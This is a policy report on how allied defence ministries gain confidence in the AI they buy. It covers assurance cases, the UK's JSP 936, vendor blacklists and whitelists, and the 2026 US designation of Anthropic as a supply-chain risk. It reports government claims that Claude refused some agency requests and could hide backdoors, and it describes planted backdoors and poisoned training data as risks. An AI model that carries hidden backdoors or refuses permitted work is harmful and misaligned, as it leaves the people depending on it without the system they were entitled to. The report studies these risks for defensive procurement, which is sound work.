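# How allied governments can gain confidence in the AI and software they buy for defence

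## What defence ministries buy and what they need to know about it

Defence ministries buy artificial intelligence (AI) and other software from private companies, for uses that range from personnel work to finding targets in video. The company is often based in another allied country, and it rarely shows the buyer all of its code, training data or methods. The ministry is still responsible for what the system does. It can list the companies or products that officials may or may not buy. It can also collect evidence about the particular system: test results, records of how its makers built it and where its parts came from, enforceable promises in the contract, and findings that an ally is willing to share.

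In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) put the US Department of Defense's portfolio of autonomy and AI systems for the 2026 fiscal year at $13.4 billion, about a fifth the size of its whole IT budget. In Britain, 26 suppliers hold contracts to provide AI decision support to a single army programme, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

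### How AI reaches a ministry

Procurement is how a ministry acquires what its forces need. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides the typical military procurement cycle into six phases. Officials (1) assess the operational need, (2) turn it into technical requirements, (3) look for possible suppliers and invite tenders, (4) evaluate the bids, negotiate and choose a supplier, (5) manage the contract and delivery, and (6) review the result.

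Ministries designed this sequence for ships, tanks and aircraft. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Before April 2026, British officials took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million, CSIS reports. That month, the ministry opened a three-month fast-track process for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. With AI, the six phases tend to overlap and repeat, because developers keep training and changing the system while the ministry is still deciding what it wants.

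A defence ministry can buy AI as part of a new platform such as a vehicle or a drone, as an upgrade to equipment already in service, as separate software that many units use, or as a cloud service that the supplier runs and continuously updates. How it buys the AI determines what it holds. If the AI is built into a drone, the ministry has a copy that keeps working, at least for a while, if the supplier disappears, whereas with a cloud service it may have only a login. Lugo and Davis see this split in US buying, between department-wide licences for commercial generative AI and specialised models that run on mission systems at the front. For the specialised models, the programme office itself has to handle integration, verification and upgrades.

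The company that holds the contract is the supplier, and the companies further up its supply chain are upstream suppliers. In an invented example, an integrator (a firm that assembles systems from other firms' parts) sells a tool for analysing drone video. One component marks military vehicles in the video, and the integrator trained it on images from a data vendor. A second component, a language model, drafts a written report on what the first has marked. The integrator adapted this model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build their products. The integrator is based in one allied country and the foundation model's developer in another. The defence ministry of the integrator's country buys the tool, as do two other allied ministries.

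### Why AI is harder to accept than a tank or an ordinary program

A ministry accepts a system when it agrees that the delivered system meets the contract. For aircraft and missiles, engineers have refined the necessary tests over decades. As Goussac and Boulanin explain, these tests assume that the same inputs under the same conditions produce the same outputs, so a measured result will repeat. Ordinary software is more complicated, but developers break a requirement for the whole system into requirements for the program, and those into instructions, so a reviewer can trace the requirement to the instructions and back.

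Machine learning makes it harder to trace software back to its requirements. Developers show a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called model weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a truck. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936, accepts that traceability often disappears at the lowest level of requirements, which makes it hard to establish that the software does what the system needs. Training data also determines some of the behaviour that code determines in other software. If the training images for the drone-video tool show tanks only in summer, the tool may miss tanks in snow, and nobody reading the code would find an error.

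Weights are also opaque, and even the developers often cannot explain in human terms why a model gave a particular output. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, adds that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that usually no formal theory guarantees how a model will behave. An image model with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same picture, so the contrast sometimes drawn between predictable machines and random AI is a little misleading. But testers cannot use the model's answers on the pictures they tried to predict its answers on others. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, since most products choose each word partly by chance.

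Even when nobody alters a system after delivery, its performance can fall because the conditions or the data have changed, which is called drift. For example, an enemy may repaint its vehicles, or the drones may get a new camera. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, though this is an illustration rather than a measured rate. Updates are the usual remedy, but retraining on new examples can damage what the model did well before. The brief also cites the European Defence Agency's 2025 finding that military AI needs updates faster than anyone can repeat the full qualification process.

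A model that the integrator takes from an upstream supplier may contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) or have been trained on data that an attacker poisoned with planted examples. CETaS, the security centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks when industry builds AI for national security, where tolerance for error is low (CETaS, 2024).

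Existing buying rules do not reliably prompt buyers to consider these matters. Lugo and Davis worked through the planning documents that the Pentagon's software buying process requires for two imaginary US programmes, an AI targeting aid and a conventional flight planner. The core rules covered general cybersecurity and delivery in stages, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing model versions, what should trigger retraining, and managing drift. Supplementary guidance filled only some of the gaps. Because this was a paper exercise, it shows what the rules leave to each programme office, but not how often a good office manages without that direction.

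### Assurance, and how to write it down

Before a ministry accepts a system, it wants assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will do what its makers or buyers claim in its intended use. Published definitions share the idea of justified confidence. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which the security company NCC Group (2026) quotes, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. The University of York defines it as "justified confidence in a property". Kapusta and colleagues add that the system must be operating within its defined scope, and that its risks need only be acceptable, since nobody can show that a system is free of risk. Assurance therefore always applies to a particular claim under particular conditions. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain.

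*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, points out that without assurance, forces may use a system before it is safe, or wait too long and miss its benefits.

Assurance is often confused with trust, compliance and certification. Trust is an attitude towards a company, usually based on its record. The integrator may have delivered excellent radar software for twenty years and still not know what went into the foundation model it bought. Compliance means that a supplier followed the rules or standard that applied. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, observes that standards essentially specify only the evidence to be produced; they leave unstated why that evidence should be enough, and the people who wrote them may never have considered a system like this one. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised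 body that a product or an organisation met a standard, normally for one version at one date. Compliance records and certificates can serve as evidence for assurance, but someone still has to argue that they are relevant to the ministry's own use.

The document that makes this argument is an assurance case, which links claims about a system to the evidence for them. It grew out of the safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. An assurance case can cover security, performance or legality in the same way. A small one for the drone-video tool, with invented figures, might look like this:

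| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, over temperate farmland and from 300 to 1,500 metres up, the tool marks at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles that a trained analyst can see in the same video. |
| Argument | The test video matches those conditions, the developers did not train on it, and the ministry received the version that the testers tried. The test result should therefore carry over to use. |
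| Evidence | A test report (930 of 1,000 vehicles marked); flight logs with place, height, season and weather; a comparison of the test video with the training images; matching digital fingerprints of the tested and the delivered files. |

The layout makes weak points easy to find. If the 1,000 sightings are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 91 to 95 per cent, which supports the claim. If they come from 20 vehicles filmed 50 times each, the test provides much weaker evidence. If the data vendor refuses to disclose its images, nobody can confirm that the model was not trained on the test video. The University of York calls such a gap an assurance deficit, meaning a specific uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. The case also does not cover night flights, false alarms or the written reports, each of which needs its own claim.

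Evidence that developers took a step is also weaker than evidence that the step worked. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, includes a sample case for the claim that a system is sufficiently robust. The supporting argument is that the developers trained the system on deliberately distorted examples, and the evidence required is proof that they did. A ministry could have that proof and still not know how well the tool handles distorted video.

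Assurance can also lapse. Kapusta and colleagues divide the work of assurance into preparing for it, establishing it and maintaining it, and they make any declaration of assurance conditional on monitoring and reassessment after the system enters service.

### Four questions about any system

A ministry needs answers to four questions, and no single test or document answers all of them.

1. Does the system work in its intended use? For the drone-video tool this covers the marks and the drafted reports, on each ministry's own drones and terrain and in the hands of its own analysts. Where a ministry buys an autonomous vehicle or robot from the civilian market, JSP 936 has staff identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions its makers designed for and the military ones, and test for drops in performance there.

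2. Could someone have tampered with it? The data vendor's images, the foundation model's weights, a borrowed code library and the update channel are all ways in. A high test score is poor reassurance here, because an attacker who plants a backdoor wants the system to pass ordinary tests.

3. Can the supplier or its government change it or cut it off? The foundation model's developer might withdraw a version or forbid a use, and its government might restrict exports. Britain's defence leaders promised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) to avoid lock-in to one vendor. In the same list of actions they undertook to work with the US government to gain access to the most advanced US models, so the dependence on a foreign government is already part of the plan.

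4. Can commanders, courts and parliaments hold those who use it to account? Suppose a drafted report calls a farm lorry a missile launcher and an officer orders a strike. Investigators would need to know which version was running, what the analyst saw, who approved the tool for that use and what that person knew of its limits.

A system can do well on one question and badly on another. The drone-video tool might be very good at finding vehicles but depend on a licence that a foreign government can revoke at short notice. A domestically built tool would avoid that risk, but it might miss half the tanks.

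### JSP 936 and the allied principles

Britain has turned much of this into instructions for its own officials. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence issued the current version of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a rulebook for the whole of defence. All ministry staff have to apply it, from the first idea for a system to its disposal. In the text, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. The rulebook covers object recognition for surveillance, decision aids and language models in personnel work, but not web search, predictive text or low-risk office tools. It applies five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It affects companies indirectly, through what officials require of them. *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Whittaker's account of the handbook that the UK's Defence AI Centre published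 in 2026, advises suppliers to expect requests for evidence about the whole system as well as scores for the model, and to treat assurance as a recurring process.

Every use of AI within the directive's scope gets one of five ethical risk ratings, which combine the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who must approve the use.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
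| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation concerned, which may delegate |

Staff rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so they need evidence that the safeguards do work. If the integrator says that an analyst will check every mark, but nobody tests whether analysts do so under pressure, staff may rate the tool's risk too low and a more junior official may approve it.

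The ministry must have the same level of confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself. A minister repeated this rule in a written answer to Parliament (Pollard, 2025, *Defence*). The directive acknowledges that this is harder with AI than with traditional software, and that teams may have to build extra capacity of their own where a supplier's evidence falls short. A supplier that relies on third-party software must make a convincing case that the ministry can still have confidence in the result. The responsible senior officer must be satisfied that AI from abroad meets UK policy. The ministry must not adopt AI at all where the uncertainty is too great.

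Practice is some way behind the directive, which its cover note describes as largely an "aiming point". A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) judged that implementation was at a formative stage, that the most significant shortage was of skilled staff, and that contract terms urgently needed to be more consistent. In 2026, CSIS was still recommending that the ministry publish what counts as adequate assurance at each of the five risk levels. Without such thresholds, two teams can apply the equal-confidence rule to the same product and demand quite different evidence.

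Other allies start from similar principles. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation, and a NATO board has since worked on a certification standard. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means roughly that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. American buyers now have further criteria to consider. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports an October memo to acquisition leaders in support of President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neither term appears in the NATO or British list. The principles that allies share do not specify an error rate or a test. Goussac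 and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect of suppliers in those concrete terms, including confidence thresholds and the documents suppliers must hand over.

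## Lists of banned and approved vendors

Governments often decide what to buy partly by using lists of named vendors or products. A blacklist names those that are banned, and a whitelist names those approved in advance. Officials may not buy outside a whitelist, or need a special reason to do so. An unknown company has to show that it meets the criteria before it can sell anything under a whitelist, whereas under a blacklist it can sell until the government finds a reason to stop it.

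### How governments ban vendors

In 2017, the US Congress barred federal agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software reads almost every file on a computer and takes frequent updates from its maker, so anyone who controlled Kaspersky could have gained deep access to American networks. Yet the products were fully certified under the US government's validation programme, as Kono and De Tomas Colatin (2023) point out in *National Approaches to the Supply Chain Cybersecurity*, a survey for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Congress was worried about what the Russian state might order the company to do with the software, which the certification did not cover.

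A year later Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. Since 2020 agencies also may not contract with a company that relies on this equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A firm that sells drone software might have to replace its office routers before it can bid.

In these cases Congress wrote the companies' names into the law. It also passed laws in 2010 and 2018 that let the head of a department exclude a company by written decision. The Defense Department used both against an American AI company in 2026.

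Other allies tend to be less explicit. Of the four countries that Kono and De Tomas Colatin compared, Britain and the United States openly target high-risk vendors such as Huawei, while Finland and Japan avoid certain countries' products without naming any vendor. Finland's telecoms regulator can order an operator to remove a device from a critical part of its network if there are serious grounds to suspect that it endangers national security, and the operator can claim compensation. By 2023 no removal had been confirmed. Few Finnish buyers had bought Chinese equipment in the first place, perhaps because Nokia dominates the home market.

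In Japan, ministries must assess supply-chain risk before sensitive IT purchases and consult the national cybersecurity centre. The centre gave advice 3,325 times in 2020 and identified risks in 190 cases. It does not publish which vendors it considered risky, so a company could lose sales in Japan without learning why.

Allies have tried to coordinate these bans, with mixed results. In 2020 the US State Department launched the Clean Network, a pledge to keep "untrusted" vendors such as Huawei and ZTE out of 5G networks, and about 60 countries and regions had joined by early 2021. The pledge is political and not legally binding. The EU's 5G "toolbox" of the same year names no suppliers and lets each member state decide which vendors are a threat. Sweden became the first member to exclude Huawei from its 5G network. A Swedish appeal court upheld the ban in 2022, and Huawei took the country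 to international arbitration. Other members acted later or not at all. In a product like the drone-video tool, which three allied ministries buy, a component might therefore be legal in one ministry's copy and illegal in another's.

### How whitelists work

The fullest official study of whitelists is *Mitigating ICT Supply Chain Risks with Qualified Bidder and Manufacturer Lists* (2021), from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A working group of officials and companies, including Cisco, Dell, HP and Microsoft, produced it. The study defines a qualified list as a list of suppliers or products approved for a given use because they meet specific criteria. To compile a list of products, officials examine and test samples against a specification. For a list of bidders or manufacturers, they set a standard and each company shows that it can meet it. This normally happens before any particular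 purchase, so later buyers can skip it.

The working group saw several advantages. Specialists do the assessment once, instead of each project office repeating it, perhaps badly. Companies can read the criteria beforehand and decide whether qualifying is worth the money. Makers of commercial technology prefer to design a product once and sell it many times, so a company that improves a product's security to get on a list will often improve it for all its customers.

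A whitelist is also expensive to run. The agency needs evaluators who know the field, and has to keep paying them because threats change, companies merge, and new applicants may have a legal right to be considered. If the agency neglects the list, buyers rely on outdated information. The working group warned that buyers may then feel safer than they are, assuming that the list covers more risks than it does. A whitelist could also strain relations between allies. The working group expected that a foreign government whose companies fail to qualify may suspect protectionism and retaliate.

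New companies bear much of the burden of qualifying. Suppose it costs £100,000. That is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company with sales of £100 million, but 10 per cent for a start-up with sales of £1 million, and the start-up has to pay before it knows whether it will win a contract. The working group acknowledged that many separate lists with different criteria make this worse. It argued that transparent criteria can also increase competition and lower prices, which is plausible where the fee is small and the list stays open. But large, established suppliers, who would find it easiest to qualify, were well represented in the group. AI companies also replace their models often, and every new version may need a new assessment.

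The working group suggested cheaper options, such as accepting tests done elsewhere or a vendor's own declaration that it meets the standard. Self-declaration helps start-ups, but it gives the ministry little more than the company's word.

### The argument for a ban

The argument for blacklisting a vendor runs roughly as follows:

1. A hostile state can force a company under its control to spy or sabotage through its products.
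2. The buyer may be unable to detect this, even with the product in hand.
3. A ban by name is quick, and every buyer can understand it.
4. The buyer can get something good enough from someone else.

If all four are true, a government does better to exclude the company than to keep examining its products.

States can compel companies to act. Under a joint US–Slovak declaration on 5G from 2020, evaluating a supplier includes checking whether a foreign government can control it "without independent judicial review". The next section covers how a ministry can judge this. Friendly states have such powers too. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary warned the American AI company Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply its models on the government's terms. A European ministry that buys American AI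 has to take such powers into account, even if it has good relations with Washington.

A hostile state also does not need to control a vendor if it can break into one, and a blacklist does not stop attacks that come through a trusted company. Kono and De Tomas Colatin cite the EU cybersecurity agency's count of 24 confirmed supply-chain attacks between January 2020 and early July 2021, more than half of them attributed to well-known state-sponsored groups.

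Tampering is hard to detect, as Kaspersky's certificate illustrates. This is true of every product that the buyer cannot fully inspect, including all large AI models, so by itself it would justify banning every vendor. It supports a ban on one company only if there is also a particular reason to distrust that company. Buyers can also reduce the doubt through inspection, as Britain tried to do with Huawei's code.

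How quickly and clearly a ban can be applied depends on whether the buyer can see who made the product. Huawei's name is printed on its routers, but users of the drone-video tool can't tell from the screen whose language model drafts its reports. To enforce a ban on that model's developer, the ministry would first need the integrator to disclose which model the tool uses. Finland could avoid Chinese equipment cheaply because it had Nokia, but where only a handful of companies make a comparable product, as with the most capable AI models, a ban may leave the forces with something worse.

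### What buyers cannot learn from a list

A buyer learns very little about a product from even an accurate list. If the drone-video integrator is on a whitelist for good cybersecurity, its tool may still fail to recognise vehicles in snow. The criteria probably covered the company's networks, staff and factories, and the CISA working group dealt mostly with security. If the tool itself is on a list of approved products, someone has tested it, but perhaps with different cameras and over different terrain from the buyer's.

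A list of suppliers also doesn't cover the companies further up the chain unless its criteria include them. An approved integrator might have bought its training images from a firm that no official has heard of. Entries can also go out of date, because a listed company may change owners or its upstream supplier may replace the foundation model overnight. A place on an approved list can be one piece of evidence in an assurance case if the ministry knows what the assessors checked, which version they had and when. Absence from a blacklist is very weak evidence, because most vendors that aren't on one have never been assessed.

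### The dispute over Claude

The bans on Kaspersky and Huawei targeted companies from rival states. In 2026 the United States applied the same kind of measure to an American company after a disagreement over usage restrictions, which are a supplier's terms forbidding certain uses of its system.

The following facts about Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By mid-2025 the company had nearly every approval the government could give: a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, the highest cloud-security authorisations for unclassified data, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, its terms for defence users prohibited mass surveillance of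 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks without human involvement.

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk is dated 3 March.

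Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo and later declarations. He argued that a company which forbids lawful uses gives itself a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. During a later operation, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Michael also described Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and said the company could disable or alter it in the middle of a war. He said the department could no longer trust Anthropic because it had exploited the negotiations for publicity and become increasingly hostile in the press. The government's lawyers pointed to an episode in 2025 when Claude refused some requests from the Centers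 for Disease Control, the US public health agency. They also argued that not buying from Anthropic would not be enough, because Claude could still reach the department through a subcontractor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and before the designation he told officials that it had no objection to the one its executive had asked about. On sabotage, the company gave evidence that it cannot see prompts or access, alter or shut down a model after delivering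 it to the department's systems. The department and its cloud providers test each new version and decide whether to install it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the company had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei offered to help with the changeover if the department preferred another supplier.

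Anthropic's evidence is stronger against the fear that it could sabotage its models remotely than against the fear that they would refuse requests. The government did not rebut the evidence about access, and it later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. But a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery, and no test can cover every request a commander might make in a war. A buyer is right to ask whether a supplier can withhold a capability, but that alone does not justify a blacklist, because the department could also test for refusals, hold out for different terms or buy another model.

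### Two statutes and two rulings

The department made separate designations under the laws Congress passed in 2010 and 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | the same, or extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
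| What the government can protect | the Defense Department's national security systems | information technology that federal agencies use |
| Warning to the company | the law does not require one; the Secretary notifies Congress | notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest requires delay |
| Less intrusive measures | the Secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and explain to Congress why | the head of the agency must find that none is reasonably available |
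| Court | ordinary federal courts | only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result in 2026 | designation struck down on 27 August | designation upheld on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation and the announcements before it were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the department. She cited officials' own words as evidence of the motive, including Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance". The officials' conduct also suggested that they did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before declaring it a risk, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By the time of the ruling, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defence.

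Lin held that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts by hostile parties, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Anthropic had also received no hearing before the penalty took effect. The department conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Lin nonetheless stressed that the department was free to choose another AI vendor.

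Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges reached the opposite result on the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found the procedure fair because the department told the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favours regulating AI.

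The courts differed partly because the laws are worded differently. One law refers to "an adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company that negotiates in the open, while the other refers to "any person", which certainly includes such a company. The later law also lets an agency act before giving notice when the need is urgent. Lin had to decide whether the constitution required a hearing first, and she found no urgency. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the designation together with the President's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and the order and the ban made the retaliation easier to see.

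The judges also disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Lin asked whether there was any reason to suspect covert sabotage. For the majority in Washington, it was enough to doubt that the product would do what the government wanted. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had leaned this way at the hearing in May, when Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

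The majority's approach gives the military more room to avoid a product that might fail it in a war. But every large language model is a black box in Rao's sense, and nearly all of them refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other large language model. If unpredictability is enough to justify a designation, the department could designate almost any AI developer it had a dispute with.

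### What the designation did outside court

The listing was not clear to everyone, and contractors reacted to the announcement more than to the law. The California court recorded that over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and that one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Trade associations complained that their members had no clear guidance on products in which Anthropic's technology was already embedded. Yet according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the same court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security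 Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised companies to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether.

US officials did not interpret the label in the same way. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and Michael posted a day later that the company was still a designated risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. An allied ministry that uses Claude, or a product built on it, would learn little from the label about whether the system is safe to use. The department had audited the Anthropic software it already had and did not claim to have found anything malicious. By the D.C. Circuit's account, the department excluded the company because of a contract term, which matters to an ally only if it wants the same term.

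### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress had required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court has widened what counts as a supply-chain risk, and that contractors cannot tell what might now get them excluded. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

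A week after the petition, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they called the security rationale a pretext, because government officials had announced the penalty on social media before starting any formal process. They also argued that a lawful process would have examined the two capabilities that Anthropic withheld, mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. They said the department had never explained why it should conduct such surveillance, how it could do so lawfully, or how such weapons would be consistent with the US commitment to use military AI in line with international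 law.

The officials warned that the ruling applies nationwide because no other court can revisit it. That is true of designations under the 2018 law, since Congress reserved review of them for the D.C. Circuit. The 2010 law is a separate way to exclude a company, but Lin ruled against the government under that law. A future Secretary who wants to exclude an American company will presumably use the 2018 law.

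By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, however. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

### When defenders still want a ban

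Kono and De Tomas Colatin accept that no measure against supply-chain attacks is perfect, least of all against state-backed attacks. They favour acting before an incident because it is hard to punish culprits afterwards, when they may be in another country or work for a company with close ties to its government. On this view, a ban makes sense where a hostile government can give a company orders that no independent court will review, and where the product has enough access to important systems that one bad update could do great damage. Kaspersky fits this description, and certifying one version of its software did not protect buyers against later instructions from Moscow.

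Judge Lin's ruling accepted that the Secretary will often be able to designate a foreign company, or act in a real emergency, without a hearing first. The Defense Department would go further and ban a domestic company whose product might fail or refuse instructions in wartime. Its best argument is that even if a ministry stops buying a product directly, other companies can still build it into what they sell to the ministry. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not keep out an AI model that anyone can buy.

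Supporters of bans also care how governments impose them. Finland confines removals to the critical parts of a network. Kono and De Tomas Colatin endorse the advice of a 2021 United Nations expert group that national measures should be transparent, objective and impartial. By that standard, Japan should publish more than the number of purchases that raised concerns, and the United States should have weighed the alternatives before announcing the ban on Anthropic.

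## Judging a supplier by who owns and controls it

A government can publish criteria and measure every vendor against them instead of naming vendors. The criteria usually cover who owns a company, who runs it, which governments can give it orders and how carefully it builds its products. Officials can apply them to an unfamiliar start-up or a firm that recently changed owners. If officials tell a company why it failed, it may be able to fix the problem, for example by buying out a shareholder.

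Most of these criteria deal with foreign ownership, control or influence. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance* describes the risk that a foreign government can direct a vendor to act maliciously, through its laws, shares in the company or outside pressure such as party membership. The vendor may have to act against its own commercial interests, so its good reputation gives a buyer limited protection.

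### Promises from companies and their governments

Levite (2019), in *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes duties for governments as well as companies. Levite interviewed officials and the legal and security officers of technology companies in several countries, including the United States, China and Israel. He had planned to write rules only for governments, some of which plant hidden access in products or weaken their encryption. The officials told him that restraint would be more feasible if companies took on matching duties that let states meet legitimate security needs. The main duties, in shortened form, are these:

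| Aim | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Do not tamper with whole product lines, and limit the harm from any other tampering | Do not create such weaknesses or help others to; keep products secure throughout their life |
| Accountability | Weigh the risks before tampering; let companies go on supporting existing customers | Fix known flaws and abuses quickly |
| Transparency | Publish clear criteria for accrediting vendors | Open products to reasonable scrutiny; tell foreign customers about home-government orders that could stop the company from honouring its contracts |
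| Receptivity | Keep channels open to companies and other governments | Respond quickly to lawful and reasonable requests for information |

Levite separates "systemic" tampering, which affects every copy of a product, from "discrete" tampering, such as an implant in one copy on its way to one target. Under Levite's proposal, governments would give up systemic tampering and need senior approval for discrete tampering. Most customers would gain from this, because they use mass-market products and no spy agency is interested in them individually. A defence ministry would gain less, because it is the sort of customer a foreign agency would single out. Levite concedes that a production run made for a single state is a grey area, and a lot of military software fits that description.

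A ministry negotiating with a supplier can already ask for two of the duties that Levite proposes for companies. He wants customers to be able to switch off remote access without disabling the product, and companies to warn foreign customers about conflicting orders from their home government. Checking whether suppliers keep these promises is harder. Levite suggests detailed records of where components came from, and an independent technical body to examine suspicious flaws. He accepts that nobody will catch every sophisticated intervention, but argues that the chance of discovery should deter some.

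### Evidence about the company and evidence about the product

A working group at the Lawfare Institute, an American publisher on law and national security, approached the problem from the buyer's side. *How Can One Know When To Trust Hardware and Software?* (Rosenzweig and Wittes, 2022) summarises its conclusions. The group calls a product trustworthy if it does what people expect of it "and nothing more". The last condition is important for defence because a tool that marks every lorry in a video correctly would pass an accuracy test even if it also sent a copy of the video to someone else.

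The group asks whether the company and its suppliers built the product competently and openly, whether the company could gain by keeping secret access for itself or others, and what protections, including legal ones, the product has against improper interference by outsiders. To answer these questions, the group recommends as much transparency as possible, someone accountable for the product, and evaluation by people independent of the company. Intel, the American chip company, commissioned and paid for the study, though the group says Intel had no editorial control.

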